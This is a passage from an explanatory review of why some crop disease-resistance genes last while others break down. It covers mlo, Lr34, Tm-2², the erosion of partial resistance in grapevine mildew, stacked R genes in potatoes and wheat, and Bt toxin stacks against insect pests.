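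A related virus, tomato brown rugose fruit virus, did overcome *Tm-2²*. Researchers first reported it in 2014, and it has since spread through Europe, the Middle East and the Americas. It typically destroys 30–50% of the yield and can force growers to abandon a crop. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tomato Brown Rugose Fruit Virus Evades Tm‐22‐Mediated Resistance*, list six amino acids in the virus's movement protein that are essential for getting past *Tm-2²*. Replacing any of four of them stopped the virus from moving between cells in plants with the gene. This virus already had a suitable protein when it emerged as a threat. An older virus would probably need several changes at once to escape in the same way, which may be why none did in 60 years.

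The gene still gives some protection against the new virus. Zhang and colleagues infected tomatoes with various doses, and at lower doses the plants with *Tm-2²* contained less virus and had milder symptoms than plants without it. At the highest dose, the difference in the upper leaves disappeared. Increasing the amount of the receptor improved resistance in *Nicotiana benthamiana*, a relative of tobacco often used for such tests.

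A replacement gene may not solve the problem for long. In *Isolation and molecular characterization of a tomato brown rugose fruit virus mutant*, Jewehan, Kiemo and colleagues (2022) have already described a mutant of the virus that breaks resistance from wild relatives of the tomato.

### Why these genes lasted

The absence of specific detection is a good explanation for why *mlo* has lasted and a plausible one for *Lr34*. It fits a wider pattern that *Concepts in plant disease resistance* describes, in which short-lived resistance nearly always comes from single genes that kill infected cells and act against specialised pathogens. It cannot explain why *Tm-2²* has lasted, because that gene detects one viral protein much as other R genes detect fungal effectors.

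For *Tm-2²*, a better explanation is that escaping the gene makes a virus less fit. But in the simple model of selection, this stops an escaping strain only if the loss of fitness is at least as large as the protected fraction of the crop. If nearly every tomato plant has *Tm-2²*, a virus could lose most of its fitness by escaping and still win. The new virus does seem to lose some fitness, since Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which its movement protein overcame the gene but transported the virus less well.

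Weak selection pressure may have helped *Lr34* last, because ordinary rust strains can still reproduce on plants that have it. Suppose a gene reduces ordinary strains' offspring by a fraction *r* on protected plants, and those plants make up a fraction *c* of the crop. The ratio of adapted to ordinary strains then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *rc*) each generation, instead of 1/(1 − *c*) when resistance is complete. If half the crop has the gene and it halves the number of offspring, an adapted strain that starts at one in a million needs about 48 generations to make up half the population, rather than 20.

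At five generations a season, 48 generations take only about ten years, so weak selection alone cannot explain a century of use. It could if adapting to *Lr34* also reduced the number of offspring a rust leaves. In the same example, an adapted strain fails to spread if it leaves at least 25% fewer offspring, compared with at least 50% fewer against complete resistance. The halving is an invented figure, and nobody has measured how much adapting to *Lr34* would reduce a rust's offspring. Weak selection is a poor explanation for *mlo*'s durability, because *mlo* stops most mildew and is in nearly all new Czech spring barleys.

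There is also the possibility of luck. Breeders have used a great many R genes, and people naturally remember the ones that lasted. Suppose all resistance genes failed at random at the same steady rate, and compare the chances that a given gene would last as long as these did:

| Gene | Years in use without failing | Chance if the average life is 5 years | Chance if it is 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
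| *Sr31* (wheat) | about 30 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20 |
| *mlo* | about 47 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 110 |
| *Tm-2²* | about 60 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 400 |
| *Lr34* | about 100 | 1 in 490 million | 1 in 22,000 |

Luck could easily explain the long record of *Sr31*, which was an ordinary R gene and did eventually fail. If genes last ten years on average and there are about a hundred of them, luck could even produce one with a record like that of *mlo*. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for *Lr34*. Genes fail at different rates and pathogens differ too, so these figures are only a rough check on how impressive a long record is.

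*mlo* protects barley through an unusual mechanism. Researchers predicted that the same kind of mildew resistance would exist in other plants, and by 2017 they had confirmed it in 12 more species. This evidence, which is independent of *mlo*'s record, makes it less likely that the gene has lasted only by luck. In most of those species, though, the durability of the resistance has not yet been tested on farms.

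Roy Johnson of the Plant Breeding Institute in Cambridge gave the standard account of how to recognise durable resistance. He discussed its definition in *Durable Resistance* (1981) and returned to the subject in *Classical Plant Breeding for Durable Resistance to Diseases*. There he argued that durable resistance has no single genetic basis or typical appearance, so breeders can identify it only after it has lasted through widespread and prolonged use. He expected the same to be true of resistance introduced by biotechnology, which would include Tamlo-R32.

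Breeders can at least rule out some bad candidates before release. Researchers tested 1,383 wild barleys from an American collection against mostly European mildew isolates, and 123 resisted all of them. They then exposed those 123 to 38 isolates from Israel, where mildew and wild barley have long lived together. Apart from the controls, one of which carried *mlo*, only one barley was still resistant.

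## Partial resistance and how it erodes

Breeders can't count on finding another *mlo*, so many rely on partial resistance. It usually comes from several genes, though *Lr34* provides it alone. Partial resistance is also called "quantitative resistance". In *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection*, Pilet-Nayel, Moury and colleagues (2017) note that this term can mean either incomplete protection or protection that depends on many genes. The two often go together, but one gene can give incomplete protection, and a few strong genes can together stop a disease completely. Much of the evidence on how long partial resistance lasts depends on which kind the researchers studied.

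### Why many small effects should last longer

A mutation that defeats an R gene conferring complete resistance lets the pathogen reproduce on plants where it previously left no offspring. When resistance comes from many weak genes, a mutation that defeats one of them gives the pathogen only slightly more offspring, so it should spread slowly.

The model of selection used above for *Lr34* gives a sense of the difference. The table shows the number of generations until strains adapted to one gene make up half the population:

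| Reduction in offspring (*r*) | Half the crop protected, starting at 1 in a million | 90% protected, starting at 1 in a million | Half the crop protected, starting at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 90% | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 48 | 23 | 8 |
| 10% | 269 | 146 | 43 |

At five generations a season, 269 generations take more than 50 years, and by then the pathogen has overcome only one of the weak genes. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues mention other possible reasons for durability, such as genes that act at different stages of infection or favour opposite changes in the pathogen.

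The table also shows, however, that a gene that reduces offspring by 90% selects for adapted strains almost as strongly as a complete R gene, even though it gives incomplete protection. Even a weak gene lasts only about nine seasons if a tenth of the pathogen population can already overcome it.

### The five-gene model

McDonald and Linde used a small model to show why people might fail to notice this kind of adaptation. A plant has five resistance genes with equal effects. The pathogen has five genes that can counteract them, with two copies of each. Each copy of the version that overcomes resistance lets the pathogen infect another 5% of the leaf. A strain with no such copies cannot infect the plant, a strain with one infects 5% of the leaf, and a strain with all ten infects half.

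Suppose the helpful versions increase from 40% to 50% of the copies, raising the average infected area from 20% to 25%. Strains vary so much that about a quarter of the time, one picked at random from the earlier population would still be more damaging than one from the later population. The weather also affects how much disease each strain causes, so a farmer who sees slightly more disease than last year has little reason to suspect evolution.

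With an R gene, by contrast, a survey can count the virulent strains. McDonald and Linde call the sudden failure of an R gene "breakdown" and the gradual loss of partial resistance "erosion". They expected the same evolutionary forces to drive both. Their model shows why erosion is hard to see but does not predict how many years it takes.

### Downy mildew on partly resistant vines

The best experimental evidence comes from grapevine downy mildew. The disease is caused by *Plasmopara viticola*, an oomycete like the potato late blight pathogen. European grapevines are very susceptible to it, so breeders have brought in resistance from wild American and Asian vines.

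For *Adaptation of a plant pathogen to partial host resistance* (2016), Delmas, Fabre and colleagues collected 103 isolates in 2012 from 22 vineyards in France, Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 49 came from susceptible varieties and 54 from partly resistant ones. They put every isolate on small leaf discs from the susceptible variety Cabernet Sauvignon and the partly resistant varieties Bronner, Prior and Regent, and counted the spores after five days.

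| Variety | Year released | Fewer spores than on Cabernet Sauvignon, all isolates | Extra spores from isolates off resistant vines | Approximate protection against isolates off susceptible vines | Approximate protection against isolates off resistant vines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronner | 1999 | 92% | 72% | 94% | 90% |
| Prior | 2008 | 71% | 59% | 78% | 65% |
| Regent | 1995 | 58% | 31% | 64% | 53% |

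The last two columns are rough calculations from the averages, assuming that both groups of isolates produce the same number of spores on Cabernet Sauvignon, which is about what Delmas and colleagues found.

All three varieties still provided useful protection, but small differences measured on leaf discs can compound in a vineyard. If nothing else limits the disease, a strain that produces 72% more spores in each cycle of infection will have about 15 times as many descendants after five cycles. The isolates from resistant vines also started producing spores sooner on Bronner and Prior.

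Delmas and colleagues compared 32 DNA markers and found no overall genetic difference between isolates from resistant and susceptible vines. All 103 isolates had different genotypes, so one aggressive clone spreading through the resistant vineyards does not explain the result. More likely, selection changed the genes that matter for infection while the populations continued to mix. If some isolates from resistant vines had recently blown in from susceptible ones, the result understates how far the mildew had adapted.

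This happened even though farmers had planted few resistant vines. Regent, the most common partly resistant variety in Germany, covered only 1.94% of the country's vineyard area. As with *Yr15* in wheat, selection within individual fields probably mattered more than how widely resistant varieties were planted nationwide.

The researchers also estimated how long adaptation should take under a typical strength of selection, counting only the pathogen's one sexual generation a year. They got 8 years for Bronner (on the market for 13), 9 for Prior (on the market for 4) and 20 for Regent (on the market for 17). Delmas and colleagues consider the estimates close, but the one for Prior is more than twice as long as the variety had been on the market. Most of the adapted isolates they tested on Prior came from other varieties, though, so the mildew may have adapted before it reached Prior.

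### General or specific aggressiveness

The isolates from resistant vines were more aggressive on resistant varieties, but they produced no more spores than the others on Cabernet Sauvignon. They also did equally well on the resistant variety they came from and on the other resistant varieties, so they had apparently adapted to partial resistance in general.

The adaptation also had no obvious drawback for the mildew, although the adapted isolates produced smaller spores on Cabernet Sauvignon. If adapted strains did worse on susceptible vines, planting some of those vines would slow their spread. Delmas and colleagues caution that they could have missed a drawback, because they grew the mildew in ideal conditions and did not test strains in competition with one another or during sexual reproduction.

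Later genetic work casts doubt on how general the adaptation was. Dvorak, Dumartinet and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel adaptation and admixture drive the evolution of virulence*, crossed mildew strains that differed in which resistant vines they could infect. They tested the offspring against three vine loci, which are particular positions in the genome. In each case, one region of the pathogen's genome had a large effect:

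- Regent carries the locus *Rpv3.1*, which encodes an ordinary immune receptor. Of 162 offspring, 88 did not set off the plant's defences, which is close to the half expected if one pathogen gene decides the outcome. Strains that escape *Rpv3.1* lack two effector genes.
- Strains that overcome *Rpv12* have also lost effector genes. The missing stretch of DNA contains three of them in Hungarian strains, five in a Swiss strain and seven in Italian strains, so the pathogen probably evolved virulence separately in each place.
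- Bronner's main resistance locus is *Rpv10*. Strains that partly overcome it have a rearranged region with seven extra genes for secreted proteins, which probably came from a recent North American introduction. One copy is enough to help the strain, which suggests that it suppresses the plant's defences.

One strain overcame *Rpv10* but not *Rpv12*, and another did the reverse, so adaptation can be quite specific. Delmas and colleagues may have seen no specificity because some of their varieties shared resistance loci. The varieties Bronner and Prior, for instance, share ancestors. Delmas and colleagues also had only 7 to 10 isolates from each tested variety or its close relatives, too few to rule out a modest difference.

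These vine loci are partial only in the sense that they reduce disease without stopping it. The pathogen can escape them through changes at one place in its genome and can gain a large advantage by doing so, but escape does not always remove all the protection. Marone Fassolo, Lecchi and colleagues (2022), in *Pathogen Adaptation to American (Rpv3-1) and Eurasian (Rpv29) Grapevine Loci*, tested 72 isolates from northern Italy on two resistant varieties. Almost three quarters could grow on at least one, but Bianca, which carries the same *Rpv3.1* locus as Regent, still reduced disease by more than 90%.

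### The potato cyst nematode and *GpaVvrn*

The potato locus *GpaVvrn* has failed much as R genes do. It comes from the wild potato *Solanum vernei* and protects against the potato cyst nematode, *Globodera pallida*, a tiny worm that feeds on roots. The locus makes more young nematodes develop into males, leaving fewer females to reproduce. Potato breeders introduced resistance from wild species after a major outbreak in the 1990s, and nematodes that overcome it have since appeared in Germany and the Netherlands.

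Schaveling, te Molder and colleagues (2026), in *The potato cyst nematode Globodera pallida overcomes major potato resistance*, tested 13 nematode populations from fields in the north-eastern Netherlands on 30 commercial potato varieties. The resistant varieties all had the same resistance, *GpaVvrn*, so a farmer who switched between them did less to interrupt selection than the number of varieties suggests.

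The researchers then grew two of the populations on a resistant potato for five generations and sequenced the DNA of each generation. Selection acted on a single locus in the nematode. They searched that locus for a gene that varied between nematodes, was active early in infection and probably encoded a secreted protein, and found *Gp-pat-1*. When they silenced the gene, the nematodes became more virulent on a resistant potato but did no better on a susceptible one, as expected of an avirulence gene.

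Schaveling and colleagues conclude that nematodes able to escape *GpaVvrn* already existed in the population and became more common because resistant potatoes were widely grown. No new mutation was needed. This is the situation in the last column of the table on selection, where a gene that reduces offspring by 90% lasts about 4 generations instead of 23. The earlier presence of these nematodes also helps explain how a worm that moves only short distances can overcome resistance in many fields. If they are already in the soil, they do not have to spread from one field to another.

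Pilet-Nayel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which nematodes overcame *GpaVvrn* after eight years of selection in the laboratory. The time depended on which other genes the potato carried. (Weak resistance genes can often prolong the life of a strong one in this way.)

### Apple scab

Apple growers also struggle to tell kinds of partial resistance apart. *Phenotyping, genetics, and “-omics” approaches to unravel and introgress enhanced resistance* distinguishes trees with many genes for resistance to scab, a fungal disease, from trees that are still partly protected by one R gene the fungus has already overcome. Both kinds get less scab than susceptible trees, but only the first presents the fungus with many separate obstacles.

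Pilet-Nayel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers infected apples with a mixture of scab strains. Resistance loci that worked against every strain did not favour any of them, while loci that worked against only some strains made those strains rarer. The first result is encouraging, but it applies only to the strains in the mixture. A strain that could evade one of the broader loci might still have an advantage. Partial resistance to apple scab can erode, and Delmas and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on this by Caffier and colleagues.

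### Selection on traits the resistance does not affect

A pathogen may also compensate for partial resistance without overcoming it. Van den Berg, Lannou and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative resistance can lead to evolutionary changes in traits not targeted*, studied this in wheat leaf rust. They used measurements of 12 rust isolates on five wheat varieties, in which larger lesions (patches of infected tissue) produced more spores.

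Researchers modelled a resistance gene that reduces the number of spores a rust fungus produces per square millimetre of lesion. In the model, the fungus cannot evolve a way around this effect, but it can evolve a different lesion size. The researchers tested whether a mutant with slightly larger or smaller lesions could spread, and repeated the test until none could. The fungus evolved larger lesions and regained some of its lost spore production. The gene still reduced spores per square millimetre by as much as before, so a breeder who tested only that trait would not notice that resistance had weakened.

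The larger lesions also made the disease worse on susceptible wheat, so farmers who had never planted the resistant variety could suffer from its use. This result depends partly on Van den Berg and colleagues' assumption that a change in lesion size on one variety produces the same change on the other. The model shows that the side effect is possible, but only field or laboratory tests can show how common it is.

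Theory and experiments suggest that vaccines that slow a pathogen's growth without preventing infection can select for more harmful pathogens. Delmas and colleagues warn against applying this directly to crops, because partial resistance in plants often reduces transmission as well. The isolates they studied showed no general increase in spore production. They also cite an experiment with potato virus Y in which adapting to partial resistance made the virus less fit on susceptible plants.

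### The case that partial resistance is more durable than it looks

Experiments like these could make partial resistance look less durable than it is. Cowger and Brown (2019), in *Durability of Quantitative Resistance in Crops*, accept that it sometimes erodes, especially when farmers plant it widely and epidemics are frequent. But they argue that it has usually lasted much longer than resistance from single R genes, and that published research probably understates its durability. Researchers are more likely to publish a paper about a variety that loses its resistance than about one that performs the same every year.

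Publication bias of this kind is very plausible. McDonald and Linde's model implies a bias in the other direction too, because people will often fail to notice slow erosion. Cowger and Brown suggest using disease ratings from variety trials over many years, which would include the varieties that nobody wrote a paper about. Such ratings would be good evidence, but if a pathogen becomes more aggressive on every variety, as in Van den Berg's model, a rating that only compares varieties with one another will barely change.

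The record of older varieties may not apply to new ones either. Breeders have difficulty selecting for many genes whose effects are small and often depend on the weather or on the variety's other genes. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues report that most breeding with DNA markers has therefore concentrated on loci with large effects. These loci are easier to find and move into new varieties, but a pathogen also gains the most by overcoming them.

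Partial resistance from many genes probably lasts longer than a single R gene, and it tends to weaken gradually. Bronner had been on the market for 13 years when Delmas and colleagues collected their isolates, and it still reduced the adapted strains' spore production by about 90%. By contrast, Digalu wheat, which relied on *SrTmp*, suffered losses of up to 100% in a single epidemic. Bronner's remaining protection gives growers time to add other controls, and Delmas and colleagues recommend combining partly resistant vines with fungicides, biological control or the removal of infected material.

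## Stacked resistance genes and the cost of releasing them singly first

Breeders stack R genes so that a strain must escape all of them before it can infect the plant. If each escape is rare and independent of the others, a strain that escapes every gene at once should be extremely rare. But the potato variety Pentland Dell had at least three R genes and lost its protection within about six years, so this reasoning can fail.

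### The arithmetic for Dutch potatoes

In *Host resistance and decision support*, Kessel, Vossen and colleagues argue for stacks using figures for late blight in the Netherlands. The country has about 160,000 hectares of potatoes, with about four square metres of leaf above each square metre of soil, or 6.4 billion square metres of leaf. If blight destroyed all of it and produced 100 spores per square millimetre, there would be about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ spores.

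Kessel and colleagues assume that one spore in 100 million has a mutation that defeats a given R gene. About 6.4 billion spores could then infect a potato that has one R gene. A spore needs both mutations to infect a potato that has two. One spore in 10¹⁶ has both, so about 64 spores could infect it. If the potato has three R genes, the chance that any spore could infect it is about 1 in 1.6 million.

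These answers depend heavily on the mutation frequency:

| Spores with a mutation that defeats a given gene | Mutants against one gene | Mutants against two genes | Mutants against three genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 640 million | 0.64 | 1 in 1.6 billion chance of one |
| 1 in 100 million | 6.4 billion | 64 | 1 in 1.6 million chance of one |
| 1 in 10 million | 64 billion | 6,400 | 1 in 1,600 chance of one |
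| 1 in 100,000 | 6.4 trillion | 64 million | 640 |

The top three rows cover the range that Kessel and colleagues give. The last row uses McDonald and Linde's illustrative rate, at which even three genes would not be enough. A three-gene stack can therefore work only if mutations are much rarer, which is doubtful for avirulence genes that change as readily as those of rice blast.

The calculation is too pessimistic in other ways. Blight never destroys the whole Dutch crop, and if it destroyed 1%, the expected number of double mutants would be 0.64 rather than 64. A strain with two working copies of an avirulence gene also has to lose both to overcome the matching R gene, so for that strain 64 would be the expected number of mutants able to overcome a single R gene.

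### How the assumptions fail

*Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* (Bourguet et al., 2016) lists the conditions for a stack to work well. Mutations to virulence must be independent, no strain may already be virulent to any of the genes, and the genes must not duplicate one another. It adds that sexual reproduction in the pathogen can reduce the advantage of a stack.

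Breeders can unknowingly stack genes that duplicate each other. Kessel and colleagues list five potato genes, including *R2* and *Rpi-blb3*, that all detect the same effector, Avr2. A strain that lost Avr2 would escape all five in a single step, even though a potato carrying them would appear well protected.

Even when two genes detect different effectors, the same strains may overcome both. In 2021 Kessel and colleagues tested 30 blight isolates from Dutch demonstration fields. Eight overcame *R8*, and the same eight overcame *R9a*, so a stack of the two genes would have stopped no more of the isolates than either gene alone. If the ability to overcome each gene were independent, only about two isolates should have overcome both. The likely reason for the overlap is the clone EU47, which overcomes both genes.

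Virulence can also build up before anyone plants a stack. The calculation counts only spores that gain all their mutations in one generation. But if virulent mutants reproduce as well as other strains on susceptible potatoes, their descendants can mutate again. After 100 generations (about five seasons at a generation a week), one spore in a million would be virulent to any given gene and one in 10¹⁸ to any given three. A fully blighted Dutch crop would then have an expected 0.64 triple mutants, a million times the earlier figure. If each virulence reduced the number of offspring by 10%, the build-up would level off and the expected number would be about 0.0006.

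Sexual reproduction matters most when strains with different virulences already exist. If sex freely mixed the virulences found in the Dutch tests of 2020 to 2023, about 1 strain in 180 would overcome *Rpi-blb2*, *Rpi-vnt1* and *Rpi-chc1* together without any new mutation. Sex also breaks up combinations, so a strain that mates every generation often loses part of its set. A pathogen that can reproduce both sexually and clonally, as late blight does in the Netherlands, can assemble a combination by mating and then multiply it by cloning.

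### Single-gene varieties as stepping stones

Growing resistance genes separately first is the surest way to lose the benefit of stacking them. Kessel and colleagues simulated a landscape with equal areas of five kinds of potato: one with no R gene, and others with gene 1, genes 1 and 2, genes 1 to 3, and all four genes. They called the intermediate varieties stepping stones.

The simple model of selection used for single genes shows why the name fits. A strain with no virulence can infect only a fifth of this landscape. One mutation against gene 1 doubles the area it can infect, so the mutant leaves twice as many offspring. A second mutation raises the area to three fifths, and so on up to the four-gene stack. Suppose each mutant starts at one in 100 million, and the next appears only when the previous one makes up half the population. The four steps then take about 27, 45, 64 and 83 generations,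 a total of 219, or about 11 years at 20 generations a year. In practice the steps would overlap, because the next mutation can happen long before a strain reaches half the population.

If farmers grow only potatoes with no R gene and potatoes with the four-gene stack, a strain that overcomes one, two or three of the genes can infect no more of the crop than before, so selection doesn't favour it. In a fully blighted Dutch crop, the chance that a spore gains all four mutations at once is about 1 in 160 trillion. The real odds of overcoming the stack are higher, because mutations can still build up by chance on the susceptible potatoes.

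Kessel and colleagues warn that there is "no way back" once a pathogen has broken a gene. That may be a little too strong, since virulence to *R2* has become less common in the Netherlands. But more than a quarter of strains can still overcome *R2*, so it adds little to a stack.

### Broccoli and the diamondback moth

The best experiments on releasing genes singly used insects. Engineers have given crops genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, for proteins that are toxic to certain insects. These proteins kill the insect directly instead of detecting it, but the question about combining genes is the same.

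Researchers at Cornell University made broccoli plants with the toxins Cry1Ac, Cry1C or both. They released diamondback moths, whose caterpillars eat plants of the cabbage family, into greenhouse cages of this broccoli. Some cages had only two-toxin plants, some had a mosaic of the two single-toxin kinds, and some had plants with one toxin followed by plants with the other.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2002), in *Plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance*, started with moths in which 3% of the relevant gene copies gave resistance to Cry1Ac and 10% gave resistance to Cry1C. After 18 generations, more than half of the copies gave resistance to Cry1Ac in every mosaic cage and every cage that began with Cry1Ac plants. In the cages with two-toxin plants, an average of 22% gave resistance to Cry1Ac and 7% to Cry1C. The stack therefore slowed the rise of Cry1Ac resistance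 considerably but did not stop it.

In *Transgenic plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance evolution* (2003), Zhao, Cao and colleagues reached a similar result over 24 generations with more resistance at the start (about 10% and 20%). They report that the stack lasted longer than the mosaic and longer than Cry1Ac plants used first in a sequence.

Farmers often grow old single-gene varieties beside new stacks, so the group next tested that arrangement. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2005), in *Concurrent use of transgenic plants expressing a single and two Bacillus thuringiensis*, kept caged moths for 24 to 26 generations, starting with resistance frequencies of about 10% for Cry1Ac and 34% for Cry1C. When one-toxin and two-toxin plants grew together, both kinds eventually failed to control the moths, but few or none of the moths from cages with only two-toxin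 plants could survive on either kind. A genetic model had predicted this outcome.

Anthony Shelton, one of the researchers, explained the result in a news release reprinted in *Bt Crops and Insect Resistance* (Chee and Lim, 2005). Insects that have already begun to adapt to one toxin become resistant to that toxin in the stack, so the stack depends more heavily on the other toxin.

Growing single-toxin plants first can let many more moths survive the stack. Suppose moths mate at random and need two resistant copies of a gene to survive each toxin. At the start, 1% could survive Cry1Ac and about 12% could survive Cry1C, so about 1 in 865 could survive both. If single-toxin plants raised the frequency of the Cry1Ac-resistant copy to 90%, about 1 moth in 11 could survive on the stack, even with no change in resistance to Cry1C.

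The researchers had bred resistance into these moths, so it was common from the start. This let them see failures within two years, but it also meant that they never tested the stack on a population in which resistance was rare. Wang, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Asian Corn Borer Resistance to Bt Toxins*, object that the limited experimental support for stacks comes mainly from one model system under ideal conditions. Their own tests therefore included pairs of toxins for which resistance to one gave some resistance to the other.

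### Two-toxin crops on farms

Australian farmers began planting two-toxin Bt cotton in 2002, and Australia stopped using single-toxin cotton two years later. American companies introduced two-toxin cotton in 2003 but kept selling the single-toxin kind. Shelton thought regulators should consider withdrawing it.

The Australian policy removed the single-toxin cotton on which pests could adapt to one toxin at a time, but the two-toxin stack still selected for resistance. *Incipient Resistance of Helicoverpa punctigera to the Cry2Ab Bt Toxin* (Downes, Parker and Mahon, 2010) reports five years of monitoring data on a native moth that attacks cotton. Gene copies that give resistance to Cry2Ab, one of the two toxins, had increased exponentially since farmers adopted the stack, and were eight times as common in cropping areas as elsewhere. This was an early warning from a gene survey, and the cotton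 had not failed.

A stack of toxins protects a crop less when the pest already resists one of them. *Multi-Toxin Resistance Enables Pink Bollworm Survival on Pyramided Bt Cotton* (Fabrick, Unnithan and colleagues, 2015) reports that pink bollworm in American fields remained susceptible to both Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab. In India it had widely overcome cotton with Cry1Ac, so a stack of the two toxins there would depend mainly on Cry2Ab. The researchers also bred pink bollworms in the laboratory with at least 18,000 times the normal resistance to Cry2Ab.

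Another laboratory test, reported in *Resistance to dual-gene Bt maize in Spodoptera frugiperda* (Santos-Amaya, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), used the fall armyworm, a maize pest. The strain came from the field and already survived on maize with the toxin Cry1F. After only ten generations of selection on maize with two other toxins, Cry1A.105 and Cry2Ab, the caterpillars could complete their life cycle on that maize. Vip3Aa20, a toxin in other varieties of Bt maize, still worked against them.

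### Blackleg in oilseed rape

One of the clearest tests of adding partial resistance to an R gene comes from oilseed rape. In field experiments, researchers exposed plants with the gene *Rlm6* year after year to *Leptosphaeria maculans*, the fungus that causes blackleg (stem canker). Pilet-Nayel and colleagues report that the fungus overcame *Rlm6* after three years in otherwise susceptible plants and after eight years in partly resistant ones.

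Partial resistance probably causes this delay by shrinking the fungal population, which then contains fewer mutants and loses more of them by chance. The simple model of selection would not predict the delay, because if partial resistance halves the offspring of every strain, the ratio of virulent to avirulent strains grows as fast as before. Experiments on pepper and potato virus Y suggest further mechanisms. Adding three partial resistance loci to a major gene made it harder for the virus to multiply, increased the number of mutations it needed and slowed the spread of virulent variants.

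How well a combination of resistance genes works can depend on details of the pathogen, as with *Rlm3* and *Rlm7*. Vasquez-Teuber, Rouxel and colleagues (2024), in *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg*, describe a fungal effector, AvrLm4-7, that *Rlm7* detects and that hides another effector, AvrLm3, from *Rlm3*. A strain with both effectors can therefore infect plants with *Rlm3* but not plants with *Rlm7*. If the strain loses the gene for AvrLm4-7, it escapes *Rlm7*, but *Rlm3* can then detect AvrLm3.

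The fungus's easiest way to escape one gene therefore exposes it to the other, which is a good reason to combine them. However, a smaller mutation might let AvrLm4-7 escape *Rlm7* while still hiding AvrLm3. That single mutation would defeat both genes, but would be counted as two in calculations for stacks. AvrLm4-7 also hides a third effector from the gene *Rlm9*.

Some of these combinations are hard to produce through ordinary breeding anyway. *Rlm4*, *Rlm7* and *Rlm9* are versions of the same gene, and *Rlm3* is probably another. A pure-breeding plant can normally carry only one version, though a hybrid can inherit a different one from each parent.

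European breeders mostly used blackleg resistance genes one after another. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues date the breakdown of *Rlm2* to 1972, *Rlm1* to 1999, *Rlm4* to about the same time and *Rlm7* to 2022. In Australia, resistance from two genes together, *LepR3* and *RlmS-LepR2*, also broke down, in 2003. *LepR3* detects the same effector as *Rlm1*, so any strain that had escaped *Rlm1* by losing that effector only had to overcome *RlmS-LepR2*.

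### Whether a stack is the best use of several genes

Bourguet ranks stacking above the other ways of using several R genes, arguing that a pathogen and its offspring should face as many different obstacles as possible. Growing plants with different genes side by side and rotating the genes over time come next, ranked about equally. Using each gene until it fails and then replacing it ranks last.

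That ranking comes from comparisons of pesticide strategies, which Bourguet extends to R genes because pesticides and R genes both select for resistant variants. There is little direct evidence from crops. In a three-year experiment with root-knot nematodes, stacked genes in pepper and lettuce lasted longer than the same genes in mixtures or rotations. But in one model, a two-gene stack performed the same as a random mixture of single-gene plants. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues cite a later model in which a mosaic of resistant and susceptible fields did at least as well as a stack.

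Bourguet also points to European wheats that have resisted yellow rust for more than 15 years and turned out to carry several resistance genes. This is encouraging, but some of these genes act mainly in adult plants, and such resistance is often partial. The wheats may therefore be better evidence for the value of partial resistance than for the value of stacking ordinary R genes.

Many studies show that a stack outlasts a single gene, but it should also have to outlast the same genes used one after another. If three genes would each last five years, using them in turn would give 15 years of protection, so the stack would have to last longer than that to be the better choice. Pentland Dell fell far short of this. When a stack fails, breeders also lose all its genes at once. Bourguet accepts that stacks could therefore fail less often but do more damage when they fail, especially if breeders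 have no other genes ready.

Recombination makes the ranking least certain for pathogens that reproduce sexually every year. In Europe, sexual spores start each season's blackleg infections. If a blackleg strain that overcomes one resistance gene mates with a strain that overcomes another, about a quarter of the offspring should overcome both, provided the two traits are inherited independently. A stack can still help if virulence to each gene is very rare, because such strains seldom meet, but growing single-gene varieties for a few years makes them common enough to meet often.

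No breeder acting alone can protect a stack of resistance genes. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues point out that breeding programmes often use the same genes independently, with little to stop them, and expect pathogens to overcome deployed stacks gradually as a result. A company that sells a potato with three resistance genes gains little from stacking them if its competitors sell the same genes in separate varieties.

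### Stacks in wheat and potatoes today

Genetic engineering lets breeders insert several genes at one place in the genome, so the plant passes them on together. The best-known wheat stack contains five genes against stem rust: *Sr22*, *Sr35*, *Sr45*, *Sr50* and *Sr55*. Kwiatek and colleagues report that it gave very high resistance in the field, but that researchers could confirm only four of the genes as working. They also report that one strain of stem rust already overcomes several of the genes.

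A newer version adds *Sr13c*, *Sr21*, *Sr26*, *Sr33* and a second copy of *Sr22*, so it has ten inserted genes but nine different ones. It resisted stem rust well over two seasons in the field, which is too short to test its durability.

Conventional breeders usually rely on DNA markers to check which genes a stack contains, but these can be misleading. Four common markers for the partial resistance gene *Lr46* gave largely conflicting results on the same wheat varieties. Kwiatek and colleagues also note that most combinations of leaf rust genes protect wheat about as well as the strongest gene in the combination does alone. A variety may therefore perform very well in a field trial even if only one of its genes is effective, in which case it has much less backup against that gene failing than its list of genes suggests.

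Potato breeders have similar plans. Kessel and colleagues recommend resistant varieties, preferably with stacked genes, and spraying only when monitoring shows that the resistance is vulnerable and forecasts predict infection. Their five field trials in Ireland and the Netherlands compared weekly spraying with a reduced programme on ordinary Désirée, the resistant variety Sárpo Mira, and Désirée engineered with genes from related potatoes. The slides do not list the added genes, so the trials are evidence about saving fungicide rather than about how long a stack lasts.

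In July 2026 the UK approved its first "precision-bred" potato, PiperPlus, a Maris Piper from The Sainsbury Laboratory. This legal category covers only genetic changes that could have happened naturally or through conventional breeding (PotatoPro, *UK Approves First Precision-Bred Disease-Resistant Maris Piper Potato*, 2026). The approval covers two lines with resistance to late blight, potato virus Y and potato leafroll virus.

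PiperPlus resists three diseases, but it may not have several genes against any one of them. A blight strain has to overcome only the blight genes, and the announcement does not say which those are or how many there are. If there is only one, planting PiperPlus widely would give late blight the kind of stepping stone that Kessel and colleagues modelled.

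## Variety mixtures as an alternative to monoculture

A stack puts several resistance (R) genes into every plant, while a variety mixture spreads them across different plants in the same field, often by mixing the seed before sowing. At first, no strain can infect every plant in the mixture, although each plant is susceptible to some strains. If the plants differ only in their R genes, breeders call the mixture a multiline.

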